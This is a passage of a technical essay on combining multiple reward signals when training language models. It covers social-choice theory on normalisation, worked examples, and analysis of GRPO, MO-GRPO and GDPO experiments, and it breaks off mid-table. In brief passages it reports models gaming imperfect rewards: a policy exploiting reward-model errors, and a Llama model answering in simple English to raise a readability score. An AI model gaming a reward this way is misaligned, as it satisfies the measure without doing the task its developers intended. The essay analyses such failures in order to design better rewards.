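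Another comparison, *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback* (Williams, 2024), found no difference between combination rules that was distinguishable from noise. Williams trained separate preference models for 12 principles, such as factuality and conciseness, on judgments by GPT-3.5-Turbo. He combined their scores in seven ways: a weighted sum, the minimum, a softened minimum, a low quantile, the median, an average with a penalty for disagreement, and the geometric mean. He used each combined score to train a version of GPT-2-medium, a small model from 2019, and GPT-4-Turbo compared the results. All seven versions beat one trained on a single preference model.

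Williams describes the geometric mean as the only one of these rules with all the properties in Kaneko and Nakamura's theorem, but his formula multiplies the scores without subtracting the zero point that the theorem requires. Some of the 12 principles were also strongly correlated, and sensible rules give similar results when signals mostly agree. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how a product with well-chosen zeros would perform when signals conflict.

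*Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues, 2025) combines a logarithm with a straight line. They choose a threshold τ for a satisfactory reward. In the version they recommend, a reward r above τ becomes ln(r − τ + 1), and a reward below it becomes 2(r − τ). Improvements above the threshold count less and less, while shortfalls count double. The straight line also avoids taking the logarithm of zero or a negative number, which is undefined.

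If every signal used this transformation and stayed above its threshold, their sum would be the logarithm of a product in which each signal's zero point is one point below its threshold. But the size of one point depends on the signal's unit, so the rule is not scale invariant. In their main experiment, Maura-Rivero and colleagues transformed only the harmlessness reward and added it to the raw helpfulness reward.

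They trained Gemma 2B, a small Google model, and compared it with a baseline trained on the plain sum. Excluding ties, a language model acting as judge preferred the new model in 75% of harmlessness comparisons and 52% of helpfulness comparisons. But 55% of the harmlessness comparisons were ties, and counting each tie as half a win lowers the harmlessness figure to 61%.

Other versions suggest that the logarithm contributes little. With the logarithm but without the double penalty, the model began dodging questions and won only 7% of untied helpfulness comparisons. With the double penalty but without the logarithm, it scored 57% on harmlessness and 59% on helpfulness, counting ties as half. The baseline gave both rewards equal weight, so part of the improvement may come from giving harmlessness more weight.

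In one of the paper's additional runs, the settings reduce the transformation to adding 3 to every helpfulness reward, which cannot change which policy is best. Yet this model also won 75% of untied harmlessness comparisons and 52% of untied helpfulness comparisons against the baseline, the same figures as the recommended version. Either the constant affected training, or two runs with the same objective can differ this much by chance. Either way, a comparison with one baseline run can't show that the shape of the transformation caused the improvement.

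## Normalising each signal and then adding

The sum needs an exchange rate between the signals, and the product needs a zero for each of them. Normalisation derives both from the scores. It measures each score relative to the others from the same signal, for example by its position between the worst and the best, and then adds the results. The developer doesn't have to supply a unit or a zero, but the ranking of two policies depends on which other policies are in the comparison.

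### Three ways to normalise

Range normalisation replaces a score r with

(r − worst) / (best − worst),

where "best" and "worst" are the signal's highest and lowest scores among the policies. If someone changes every score from r to ar + b, with a above 0, the b cancels in the subtractions and the a cancels in the division. The same happens in variance normalisation, which replaces r with

(r − mean) / standard deviation.

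Rank normalisation keeps only the order of the policies on each signal. A policy gets one point for every policy it beats on that signal and half a point for every policy it ties with. Adding these points across signals gives the Borda count, a voting rule.

Rater 1's scores of 9, 5 and 1 have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 3.27, so variance normalisation turns them into 1.22, 0 and −1.22. Rater 2's scores of 2, 5 and 6 have a mean of 4.33 and a standard deviation of 1.70, so they become −1.37, 0.39 and 0.98.

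| Total after normalising | X | Y | Z | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 1 | 1.25 | 1 | Y |
| Variance | −0.15 | 0.39 | −0.24 | Y |
| Rank | 2 | 2 | 2 | All tied |

The summed ranks tie because the two raters have exactly opposite orders. Rater 2 likes Y almost as much as Z, which puts Y ahead under the other two methods, but ranks don't record this. Ranks do stay the same under any recoding that preserves order, so they suit verbal ratings.

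Range and variance normalisation both divide each signal by a measure of its spread. Adding the results gives a weighted sum of the original signals, with an exchange rate equal to the ratio of the two spreads. Rater 1's range is 8 and rater 2's is 4, so range normalisation makes one of rater 2's points worth two of rater 1's. Variance normalisation makes it worth 1.92, the ratio of the standard deviations. Y comes first at any exchange rate between 4/3 and 4, so both methods pick it.

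All three methods satisfy symmetry and the Pareto condition, and their results don't depend on each signal's units or zero point. They avoid the impossibility result only because they violate independence. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post on combining utility functions, notes that every normalisation violates independence if it satisfies the Pareto condition and doesn't let one party decide everything.

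### How much independence relative utilitarianism gives up

Rules can violate independence to different degrees. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, derive the sum of range-normalised utilities from weakened versions of Arrow's axioms. They mainly weaken independence, by removing the part of Arrow's version that stops the social ranking from responding to how strongly people prefer one option to another.

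We can measure strength of preference only by bringing in other options. Comparing X and Y shows that rater 2 prefers Y, but not by how much. If rater 2 is indifferent between getting Y for certain and a gamble with a 75% chance of Z and a 25% chance of X, then Y lies three quarters of the way from X to Z. The abstract by Dhillon and Mertens opens with a quotation making this point, that if comparisons between people must rest on their preferences alone, we have to give up independence.

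The weaker axiom, as stated in Dhillon's *Extended Paretian Rules and Relative Utilitarianism* (1995), concerns two sets of preferences that agree about some group of options. If both sets have, for each option outside the group, some mixture of options inside it that everyone finds exactly as good, then the social ranking within the group must be the same for both sets.

A policy V that scored (5, 4) would be such an option. An even mixture of X and Z also averages 5 for rater 1 and 4 for rater 2, so adding V must not change how X, Y and Z rank. Arrow's axiom would require this for any added policy. Dhillon's requires it only when a mixture of existing policies already matches the new policy's scores, so adding a policy that is worse for some rater than anything in the group can change the ranking.

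The other axioms then have to fix how much each person counts. Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, do this with a trade between two people. Suppose one person loses a small probability of getting their favourite option and gets their least favourite instead. How much probability must move the other way for a second person to make up for it? Börgers and Choo call the answer a marginal rate of substitution, and show in four steps that it must always be 1:

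1. The strong Pareto condition, together with expected utility, gives a weighted sum of range-normalised utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem. The weights may still depend on everyone's preferences.
2. *Separability* requires the rate between two people to depend only on their own preferences. Each person's weight then can't depend on anyone else's tastes, which excludes extra weight for people who disagree with the majority.
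3. *Invariance* requires the rates to stay the same when people change their minds only about redundant options. It makes each person's weight constant, which excludes discounting people for bad taste.
4. Anonymity makes the constants equal.

The proof needs at least three people, more than six times as many options as people, and no two people with identical preferences. It therefore doesn't cover a developer with two reward signals. Börgers and Choo leave open whether a natural set of axioms covers every combination of preferences. They also report errors in the published version of Dhillon's theorem and don't know whether anyone can repair it. Several other derivations exist, including one by Karni and Weymark (2024) from an impartiality axiom about two people with equally strong, opposite preferences.

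These theorems seem to produce comparisons between people without assuming any. Dhillon remarks that her axioms start with no comparability and end with full comparability, and that if one axiom is responsible, it must be anonymity. When anonymity is applied to preferences instead of numbers, it forbids using different scales for people with the same preferences. Her axioms then tie each person's scale to the distance between that person's best and worst options.

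Pivato (2007), in *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution*, makes the assumption explicit in one of his axioms, which concerns an arbitrator choosing among bargaining methods. The arbitrator must be indifferent between a method that gives all the gains to one person and one that gives them all to another. Anyone who thinks that some people have more at stake will reject this axiom. Pivato also considers a person who doesn't know which role they will have in a long series of random bargains. For a certain class of such bargains, the plain sum is best for this person if utilities are comparable, and relative utilitarianism is best among methods that don't depend on the units or zero points of anyone's utility.

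### Equal say and the case for variance

Range normalisation uses only the highest and lowest scores of each signal, which makes it sensitive to the shape of the distribution. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord object to it for this reason in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. They mainly discuss how a person who finds several ethical theories partly credible should weigh them against each other, which raises the same problem of units.

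In one of their cases, Sophie is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism whose best and worst outcomes are ten billion happy lives and ten billion lives of agony. She gives 1% credence to a theory on which lying is absolutely wrong. That theory puts almost every option into one of two classes, so range normalisation makes a single lie about as serious as the difference between utilitarianism's best and worst outcomes. Sophie then must not lie to a murderer to save her family, even though she is nearly certain that she should.

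A pass-or-fail check has the same two-class shape. Suppose half of 100 responses pass a check, and a reward model gives one response −50, another 50, half of the rest −1 and the other half 1. Range normalisation makes the gap between a pass and a fail 1 and shrinks the reward model's typical gap from 2 to 0.02, so the check counts 50 times as much. After variance normalisation, the gaps are 2 and 0.28, so the check counts about 7 times as much.

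Cotton-Barratt and colleagues look for a method that gives each theory an *equal say*. They first measure a theory's say by how far its scores are from uniform, because a theory that scores every option the same has no effect on the decision. Rater 1's scores form the point (9, 5, 1). The nearest point with three equal coordinates is (5, 5, 5), at a straight-line distance of 5.66. Rater 2's scores form the point (2, 5, 6), and the nearest such point is (4.33, 4.33, 4.33), at a distance of 2.94. For a fixed number of options, this distance is proportional to the standard deviation, so equal distances mean equal variances.

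Other ways of measuring distance lead to other methods. If distance is the largest difference on any one option, the argument supports range normalisation. If it is the sum of the differences, the argument supports equalising the average distance from the median. This last method least reduces the influence of the reward model with two extreme scores, since the check would count only about twice as much. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer straight-line distance because it treats all directions alike, but admit that this is partly a matter of mathematical taste.

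Their second argument adapts the idea of voting power. It measures a theory's power by how much decisions improve, on average and by that theory's own scores, when the theory gets slightly more weight. Only variance normalisation makes this improvement the same for every theory while using one set of scales throughout. If we count only how often the extra weight changes the decision, and not how much the change matters, the argument instead supports equalising the average difference between two options.

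The case for variance normalisation therefore depends on wanting each theory to have an equal say. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that theories, unlike people, cannot be treated unfairly, and that some theories may have more at stake. They disagree among themselves about whether equal say is evidence of how theories really compare, but they think it can guide someone who has no better way to compare theories, or who wants to keep one theory with enormous stakes from determining every decision.

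### A policy that nobody would choose

A fourth policy, W, scores 5 with rater 1 and −14 with rater 2. It is no better than Y for rater 1 and far worse for rater 2, so no sensible rule would choose it. But adding it widens rater 2's range from 4 points to 20.

| After range normalisation | X | Y | Z | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Rater 2 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 1.8 | 1.45 | 1 | 0.5 |

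X now ranks first because rater 2's preference for Y over X is now worth 0.15, down from 0.75, while rater 1's preference for X over Y is still worth 0.5. W's score from rater 2 only has to fall below 0 for X to overtake Y.

Choosing another measure of spread doesn't help. The next table shows how many of rater 1's points one of rater 2's points is worth under six measures. The last two come from objections to range normalisation by Amartya Sen and the philosopher Andrew Sepielli, who asked why anyone should equalise the range rather than some other quantity.

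| Spread that the method equalises | Without W | With W |
|---|---|---|
| Range | 2.00 | 0.40 |
| Standard deviation | 1.92 | 0.35 |
| Average distance from the median | 2.00 | 0.35 |
| Average difference between two policies | 2.00 | 0.38 |
| Best minus mean (Sepielli) | 2.40 | 0.64 |
| Mean minus worst (Sen) | 1.71 | 0.29 |

Every rate in the middle column puts Y first, and every rate in the right-hand column puts X first. Adding W also changes the result under ranks, from a three-way tie to a win for X, with totals of 4 for X, 3.5 for Y, 3 for Z and 1.5 for W. Ranks do limit W's effect, because these totals are the same whether rater 2 gives W −14 or −14,000.

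The mechanism behind the switch to X can also give the right answer. Peitler and Schlag (2023), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, discuss an example from Pearce about five children. Under option x, four of them get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under option y, those four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth recovers. If we normalise over only these two options, x wins by 4 to 1. If we also include options in which each of the other children dies, the loss of one toy becomes tiny on those four children's scales, and y wins by nearly 5 to 4.

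W might show that rater 2's 3-point gap between X and Y is small compared with what could go wrong, or it might be a broken policy that nobody would ever deploy. We can't tell which from the scores alone.

### Which policies should set the scale?

Peitler and Schlag show that the two natural answers correspond to two different ways of relaxing Arrow's assumptions. Arrow required the ranking to ignore preferences about options that aren't available. He also assumed, without listing it as an axiom, that the ranking doesn't depend on which options are available. Peitler and Schlag keep one requirement intact, and weaken the other so that it covers only options that lie within everyone's existing range. With expected utility, strong Pareto and anonymity, each choice gives a unique rule:

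- If the ranking may depend on the menu, each person's best and worst *available* options become 1 and 0.
- If the ranking may depend on unavailable options, each person's best and worst *possible* options become 1 and 0.

Normalising over the menu can produce cycles. With only two policies on the menu, range normalisation gives each rater's favourite a 1 and the other a 0, so the total is a majority vote. Suppose three raters rank the policies A–B–C, B–C–A and C–A–B. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. Variance normalisation does the same, with 1 and −1 in place of 1 and 0. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove that every method in their class has this problem if it sets a new scale for each decision. Such methods also can't give a rater more weight when a decision matters more to them, because each rater's scores always have the same spread after normalising.

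They therefore prefer a single scale for all decisions. Variance normalisation then needs a *measure* over options, meaning a rule for how much each option counts towards the mean and the spread. Counting every option once doesn't work, because the result depends on how we divide up the options. Suppose the developer trains Z twice and includes both copies in the comparison of X, Y and Z. The ranges stay the same, but the standard deviations become 3.32 and 1.64. The exchange rate rises from 1.92 to 2.02, and Z, previously last, now ranks above X.

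Cotton-Barratt and colleagues propose weighting options by the probability that the decision-maker would have given them before learning anything about the world. They accept that this is hard to use, because they aim to say which decision is correct, not how to make it. A developer needs a procedure, and the nearest practical equivalent may be to sample responses from the reference model on a fixed set of prompts and use them to compute each signal's mean and standard deviation.

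If the developer measures each signal's spread once and stores it, the spread becomes a fixed benchmark, as in Nebel's interval-weighted summation, and the method meets independence. It no longer does if the developer recomputes the spread for every prompt, as GRPO does.

Using all feasible policies instead would follow the theory more closely, but it is hardly practical for language models. Finding a signal's best feasible value requires training a policy on that signal alone, and the policy may exploit errors in the reward model instead of producing good responses. The worst value could come from any kind of gibberish, which is the problem described earlier for the product's zero.

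Another problem with ranges is that they usually grow with sample size. For a signal whose scores follow a normal distribution, the range of 4 samples averages 2.1 standard deviations, while the range of 100 samples averages 5.0. A pass-or-fail check has a range of 1 in any sample with at least one pass and one fail. Taking more samples therefore lowers the first signal's weight relative to the check, even though neither signal has changed. The standard deviation varies much less with sample size.

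A developer also has to decide whether to normalise each signal by its spread across individual responses or by the spread of its averages across policies. Two signals can vary equally across responses while their policy averages vary by very different amounts. If every policy has nearly the same average on one signal, normalising by responses leaves that signal with little influence on which policy is chosen. Normalising by the averages would magnify the differences between policies enough to give the signal as much influence as the others, but it would magnify any sampling error in those averages by the same factor.

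Pivato sets each person's utility to 0 at the status quo instead of at their worst option, and to 1 at the most that person could get without leaving anyone below the status quo. If the status quo is a reference model that scores (1, 2), X, Y and Z get the same totals as before: 1, 1.25 and 1. Adding W doesn't change these totals, because W is worse than the reference model for rater 2 and so can't set the top of either scale. But a new policy that scored (21, 2) would stretch rater 1's scale and lower Y's total to 0.95, below Z's.

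### Two ways to average people's weights

Sometimes each person's preferences come as a list of weights. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) asked people to compare the overall results of different policies for allocating donor hearts, including deaths on the waiting list, outcomes after transplant and equity. From about 40 answers per participant, their algorithm estimated the weight that person gave each objective. They then combined the participants' weights into one utility function and searched for the allocation policy that maximised it.

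Doubling all of one person's weights doesn't change their choices, so the weights need a standard size. Zilberstein and colleagues scale the weights either to sum to 1 or to form a vector of length 1, depending on the algorithm. The two standards are equivalent for a single person but can give different answers when we average several people's weights.

Suppose one person cares only about the first objective and has weights (1, 0), while another has weights (3, 4).

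| Standard | First person | Second person | Average | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length 1 | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.8, 0.4) | 2 to 1 |
| Sum 1 | (1, 0) | (0.43, 0.57) | (0.71, 0.29) | 2.5 to 1 |

A change that lowers the first objective by one point and raises the second by 2.2 points would increase the first average but decrease the second average.

These standards are range and variance normalisation in another form. If each objective can take any value from 0 to 1 independently of the others, a person's utility ranges from 0 to the sum of their weights, so making the weights sum to 1 is range normalisation. If the objectives are uncorrelated and equally variable, the standard deviation of a person's utility is proportional to the length of their weight vector, so making the length 1 is variance normalisation. Choosing one of these standards, even for technical convenience, therefore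 implies a view about which outcomes are possible and how to compare people across them.

The choice also affects how we measure success. Zilberstein and colleagues report that current US policy achieves 0.66 of the best value possible with hindsight, and that their optimised policy achieves 0.95. They calculate both figures with the combined utility function, so a different standard could change the figures as well as the policy.

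### Ranks as volumes

Rank normalisation scores a policy by the number of policies it beats. Because there are infinitely many feasible policies, Alamdari and colleagues replace this count with the volume of the set of policies it beats.

They work with Markov decision processes and describe a policy by how often it visits each state and takes each action there. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point, and the points for all policies fill a solid with flat faces. A policy's rank for an agent is the fraction of the solid's volume made up of policies the agent likes less. Changing the unit or zero point of the agent's rewards doesn't affect this fraction.

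In the three-policy example, if the developer can mix X, Y and Z in any proportions, the mixtures fill a triangle with the three policies at its corners. Rater 1 prefers Y to half of the triangle and rater 2 prefers it to three quarters, so Y gets 0.5 and 0.75. X and Z each get 1 from one rater and 0 from the other. The totals for X, Y and Z are 1, 1.25 and 1, the same as under range normalisation, and no mixture scores higher than Y. Volumes recover the information about rater 2 that plain ranks lost.

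Alamdari and colleagues also consider maximising the lowest rank, which they call *max-quantile fairness*. In the example, this selects Y 89% of the time and X 11% of the time, and each rater prefers that mixture to 60% of all mixtures. To find such a policy in general, they guess a rank, work out the reward each agent needs to reach it, and check whether any policy gives every agent enough. They then raise or lower the guess.

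They prove that some policy always gives every agent a rank of at least 1/e, or about 37%, however many agents there are and however much they disagree. To see why the guarantee can't be much higher, imagine one state, three actions, and three agents who each want to avoid a different action. Every policy takes some action at least a third of the time, and the agent who dislikes that action prefers the policy to at most 4/9 of the alternatives. With more actions and agents, the limit falls towards 1/e. (The example in the paper has agents who each *want* a different action, but there the even policy beats 5/9 of the alternatives for everyone, so the preferences need reversing.)

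Other voting rules are harder to compute. Maximising the number of agents who get their best policy is intractable even approximately, and so is exactly maximising the number who get a policy in roughly their top eighth. Alamdari and colleagues don't know whether an efficient method exists for the Borda count, so they use a general-purpose solver for optimisation problems with yes-or-no variables.

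Their experiments simulate an inspector who can check at most one of five warehouses at each step. An unchecked warehouse can become risky and then have an incident. Each agent receives penalties for incidents at certain warehouses, and a randomly chosen factor scales that agent's penalties. The researchers sampled 500,000 random policies to estimate the ranks, and averaged the results over 10 simulated environments. The table gives the Gini index, which is 0 when all agents do equally well, and the geometric mean, both calculated from the agents' range-normalised returns.

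| Rule | Gini, 5 agents | Geometric mean, 5 agents | Gini, 10 agents | Geometric mean, 10 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of returns | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| Worst-off agent first | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Borda count | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| Max-quantile | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.65 |

When five agents each cared about a different warehouse, the plain sum almost ignored one agent. The two rank-based rules treated the agents nearly equally and had a geometric mean ten times as high.

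The comparison shows that arbitrary scales can do a lot of harm, but not that ranks are the best remedy. The sum and the worst-off rule used raw returns, with their random scales, while the measures of success used normalised returns. Alamdari and colleagues didn't test the sum of range-normalised returns, which would also have removed the random scales and is much easier to compute.

Like variance, volumes depend on how we describe the options. Suppose there are two actions, and an agent likes only the first. A policy that picks each action half the time beats half of all policies. If we split the second action into two versions with identical effects, the same policy beats three quarters of them. A language model's possible responses include countless paraphrases, so it is unclear which way of counting is right. Volumes also don't solve the problem of the unchosen policy. If the developer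 can also mix in W, the totals become 1.67 for X and 1.49 for Y.

### What raters can still gain by misreporting

Under the plain sum, a rater can gain influence by multiplying all their scores by 10. Pivato gives this as a reason to want a rule whose result doesn't depend on any rater's units. Normalisation stops this tactic, but a rater can still gain by changing the relative sizes of their scores.

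Among the same four policies, X wins under range normalisation by 1.8 to 1.45 when the scores are honest. Rater 2 likes only W less than X. Rater 2 could claim to like W as much as X by reporting 2 for W instead of −14.

| | X | Y | Z | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 2's true scores | 2 | 5 | 6 | −14 |
| Rater 2's reported scores | 2 | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| Reported scores, normalised | 0 | 0.75 | 1 | 0 |
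| Rater 1's scores, normalised | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Total | 1 | 1.25 | 1 | 0.5 |

Y now wins, and rater 2's true score for the chosen policy rises from 2 to 5. The lie carries little risk, since W still comes last. Rater 2 gains by hiding a strong dislike of W, because reporting it would use up most of the scale on a policy that was never going to win.

The same report works under variance normalisation, where it raises the exchange rate from 0.35 to 1.58. Under rank normalisation, rater 2 can get Y chosen by placing W above X, which makes the totals 3 for X, 3.5 for Y, 3 for Z and 2.5 for W. This is riskier, because if both raters raised W to second place, W would win with 4 points, against 3 each for X and Z and 2 for Y.

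In a large group under range normalisation, a rater who knows roughly which policies have a chance usually does best by giving each policy either the top score or the bottom one. The scores then lose the information about strength of preference that the method was meant to use. Variance normalisation discourages this somewhat, because moving scores to the extremes increases their standard deviation, so normalising shrinks every gap between them. But honest scoring still isn't always the rater's best strategy. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* notes that no normalisation is immune to lying if it respects the Pareto condition and isn't a dictatorship.

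The outcome can still be good when many people misreport their preferences. In *Manipulation of Preferences and Relative Utilitarianism*, Sobel studies people who divide several goods by reporting utility functions, which an arbitrator normalises and adds. He compares the results with a market in which everyone has the same budget. Roughly, any division that such a market could produce from people's true preferences is also an equilibrium of the reporting game, where nobody can gain by changing only their own report. Under some conditions, these are the only equilibria in which nobody randomises. But the result applies to goods that people can divide, whereas raters of a language model must share one policy.

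The people who maintain an automatic check can unintentionally have the same effect as a rater who lies. If a team decides that a reward model's rare, very low scores are errors and replaces every score below 2 with 2, it makes the same change that rater 2 did. Under range or variance normalisation, every remaining gap between scores in that signal then counts for more, and a policy that the team never looked at may move into first place.

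## What normalisation does during reinforcement learning

During training, the usual methods normalise rewards across the few responses the model has just written to one prompt, since there is no list of finished policies to normalise over. How much one signal counts relative to another then depends on which responses are in the group, so it differs between prompts and changes as the model learns.

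### GRPO with a summed reward

GRPO handles each prompt in four steps:

1. The current policy writes a group of responses, typically between 4 and 16.
2. The training code scores each response on every signal and adds the scores.
3. It subtracts the group's mean total from each response's total and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the response's *advantage*.
4. Training raises the probability of every token in a response with a positive advantage, and lowers it if the advantage is negative. *Clipping* removes the incentive to move a token's probability further once it has changed by a set proportion.

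Step 3 makes the advantages independent of the total reward's scale and zero point. This suits Bradley–Terry rewards, whose zero point is arbitrary for each prompt. But it doesn't put the separate signals on a common scale, so with the tool-calling rewards described earlier, correctness (−3 to 3) still outweighs format (0 or 1) by six to one within the group.

The division also changes the balance between groups. Suppose four responses to one prompt are all fully correct, but only one has the right format. Their totals are 4, 3, 3 and 3, and their advantages are 1.73 for the first and −0.58 for the others. On another prompt, all four responses have the right format, but one scores 3 for correctness and the others score −3. Their totals are 4, −2, −2 and −2, which give the same advantages. A one-point difference in format in the first group therefore produces the same advantages as a six-point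 difference in correctness in the second, so GRPO doesn't maximise the plain sum of the rewards even when that sum is its input.

A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division. The advantages are then 0.75 and −0.25 in the first group, and 4.5 and −1.5 in the second, which restores the six-to-one ratio.

*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) measures how much a signal dominates by the correlation between that signal and the advantage. For uncorrelated signals and very large groups, this correlation is the signal's standard deviation divided by that of the total reward. Two signals with standard deviations of 1 and 5 have correlations of 0.20 and 0.98 with the advantage, so the first has little effect on training.

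### Normalising each reward first

MO-GRPO swaps the order of the steps. It normalises the variance of each signal within the group and then adds the results. In the last example, both correlations become 0.71.

As with any variance normalisation, the result doesn't depend on the unit or zero point of any reward. Ichihara and colleagues prove that changing either one preserves the order of the advantages, and show that this isn't true of GRPO on a summed reward.

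Two signals are always equally correlated with the advantage, but three or more may not be. For example, if a developer includes the same check twice alongside one unrelated signal, the duplicated check's correlation with the advantage is 0.89 and the unrelated signal's is 0.45.

GDPO, the method by Liu and colleagues, also normalises each reward within the group and adds the results, then normalises the totals over the whole batch of prompts. Each signal's normalised scores average zero within each group, so the batch step only divides all the advantages by one number. This scaling stops the advantages from growing as the developer adds signals, and leaves the exchange rates between signals unchanged. Without the batch step, some training runs failed to converge.

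Liu and colleagues argue for GDPO with an example of two responses and two pass-or-fail rewards. The table shows the advantages, calculated with a standard deviation that divides by one less than the number of responses.

| Checks that the two responses pass | GRPO | GRPO without the division | GDPO before the batch step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | ±0.71 | ±0.5 | ±0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | ±0.71 | ±1 | ±1.41 |
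| 1 and 2 | ±0.71 | ±0.5 | ±0.71 |
| The same number | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GRPO gives the better response the same advantage whether it leads by one check or by two. Liu and colleagues say that a lead of two should produce a stronger signal, as it does under GDPO. But every entry in the GDPO column is 1.41 times the entry to its left, so for two responses GDPO has the same effect as leaving out the division, apart from that constant factor.

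For larger groups, Liu and colleagues count the distinct sets of advantages each method can produce, and GDPO's count is far higher than that of either version of GRPO. A higher count isn't necessarily better, since it doesn't show that the advantages are in the right proportions. One of their illustrations also seems to be mistaken. Three responses score 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other. Every total is 1, so GRPO gives no signal, but they state that GDPO's advantages are not zero. These should also be zero, because the second reward is always 1 minus the first, which makes the two sets of normalised scores exact opposites that cancel.

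### The exchange rate for pass-or-fail checks

We can calculate exactly the exchange rate that normalisation sets for a pass-or-fail check. If a fraction p of the group passes, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). A pass then gets an advantage of √((1 − p)/p), and a fail gets −√(p/(1 − p)).

Suppose 1 response in a group of 16 passes check A and 8 pass check B. After normalisation, passing A is worth 3.87 and failing it −0.26, while passing B is worth 1 and failing it −1. A response that passes only A therefore totals 2.87, and one that passes only B totals 0.74. The plain sum would rank them equally.

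Training moves the policy in the direction of the average, over responses, of the advantage times the gradient of the response's log-probability. If the advantage were just the reward of 0 or 1, this average would be the gradient of the pass rate p. Subtracting the mean reward does not change the direction on average, and dividing by the standard deviation divides the gradient by √(p(1 − p)). A small rise in the pass rate therefore counts 1/√(p(1 − p)) times as much as it would under the plain sum.

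That expression is the slope of 2·arcsin(√p). With very large groups and no clipping, training therefore climbs the sum of 2·arcsin(√p) over all the checks, averaged over prompts. (Some versions of GRPO also divide each response's contribution by its length, which this calculation leaves out.)

The function flattens as p rises towards one half and steepens again beyond it, so its sum over two checks can be higher for either a balanced or an unbalanced policy. Pass rates of 0.4 and 0.4 give a sum of 2.74, which is higher than the 2.63 from 0.1 and 0.7. But 0.6 and 0.6 give 3.54, which is lower than the 3.66 from 0.3 and 0.9. The plain sum of pass rates is the same within each pair of policies, and the Nash product is higher for the balanced policy both times.

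Groups are small in practice, which weakens the effect. The next table gives the weight on a small rise in the pass rate, p. For the Nash product with its zero set at a pass rate of 0, the weight is 1/p.

| Rule | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Normalised, groups of 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Normalised, groups of 4 | 1.69 | 1.62 | 1.69 | 1.73 |
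| Normalised, groups of 16 | 2.85 | 1.93 | 2.85 | 3.73 |
| Normalised, very large groups | 3.33 | 2 | 3.33 | 10.05 |
| Nash product | 10 | 2 | 1.11 | 1.01 |

The important comparison is between weights in the same row. In groups of 4, these weights hardly vary, so normalising several pass-or-fail checks separately is nearly the same as adding their pass rates. In larger groups, a check gets the same extra weight whether it nearly always fails or nearly always passes. The Nash product gives extra weight only to a check that nearly always fails.

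Suppose the model answers a prompt correctly half the time and keeps within a length limit 99% of the time. With very large groups, one percentage point of compliance with the limit is then worth five points of correctness. With groups of 16, it is worth about two. On a prompt where the model is correct 99% of the time and meets the limit half the time, these ratios are reversed. No one sets the ratios deliberately, and they change as the pass rates change.

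Normalisation also magnifies small differences in signals that have many possible values. Suppose a reward model gives four responses 7.00, 7.01, 7.01 and 7.02. These normalise to −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41, the same as scores of 2, 7, 7 and 12 would. If the differences of 0.01 are noise, the noise affects training as strongly as a real difference in quality would. Developers often add a small constant to the standard deviation, but this only helps if the constant is similar in size to the noise. GRPO on a summed reward has this problem only when the other signals barely vary within the group.

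### MO-GRPO's experiments

Ichihara and colleagues first tested MO-GRPO on a simulated slot machine with 50 arms and three rewards. Each arm had nearly the same expected reward on all three signals, but the noise had a standard deviation of 10 on the first, 1 on the second and 0.1 on the third. The second signal also included a small negative multiple of the first. GRPO and Dr. GRPO improved the two less noisy rewards slowly or not at all, while MO-GRPO improved all three.

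In the slot-machine test, the signals with the smallest spread were also the most reliable, so raising their weight was bound to help. The test therefore shows that MO-GRPO can prevent a noisy signal from dominating, but it doesn't test whether the method gives too much weight to a signal whose small spread is itself noise, such as the reward model with scores near 7.

The next experiment trained small language models to translate English into readable Japanese. One reward came from BLEURT, a learned measure of translation quality, and the other from a readability formula for Japanese. The readability scores varied more. Trained with GRPO, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters learned to answer in simple English. One such answer scored 0.99 for readability and 0.57 on BLEURT, while a Japanese translation of the same text by a model trained with MO-GRPO scored 0.40 and 0.69.

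GPT-4o-mini then compared each trained model's translations with those of the untrained model, so 50% means no change.

| Model | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | MO-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarashina | 66.0% | 68.4% | 76.8% |
| Qwen | 53.0% | 69.6% | 88.8% |
| Llama | 35.6% | 42.6% | 68.8% |

The two training scores captured little of what made the judge prefer the trained Qwen model. With MO-GRPO, its BLEURT score stayed at 0.67 and its readability score rose only from 0.66 to 0.67, yet the judge preferred it 88.8% of the time.

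The same fault appeared in translation into Chinese, where 69% of the Llama model's outputs were not in Chinese after GRPO, compared with 15% before training and 6% after MO-GRPO. Ichihara and colleagues also tested a reward with a large penalty for the wrong language. This reduced the share to 1.2% with GRPO and 0.6% with MO-GRPO, and the judge preferred the trained model 71.5% of the time with GRPO and 74.0% with MO-GRPO. So most of MO-GRPO's earlier advantage came from limiting the harm done by a readability score that could be high for text in the wrong language.

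### GDPO on tool calling

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models to call software tools, using 4,000 examples and groups of four responses. They repeated each training run five times and tested the models on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard. These are the average results for the model with 1.5 billion parameters:

| Method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 17.88% | 4.74% |
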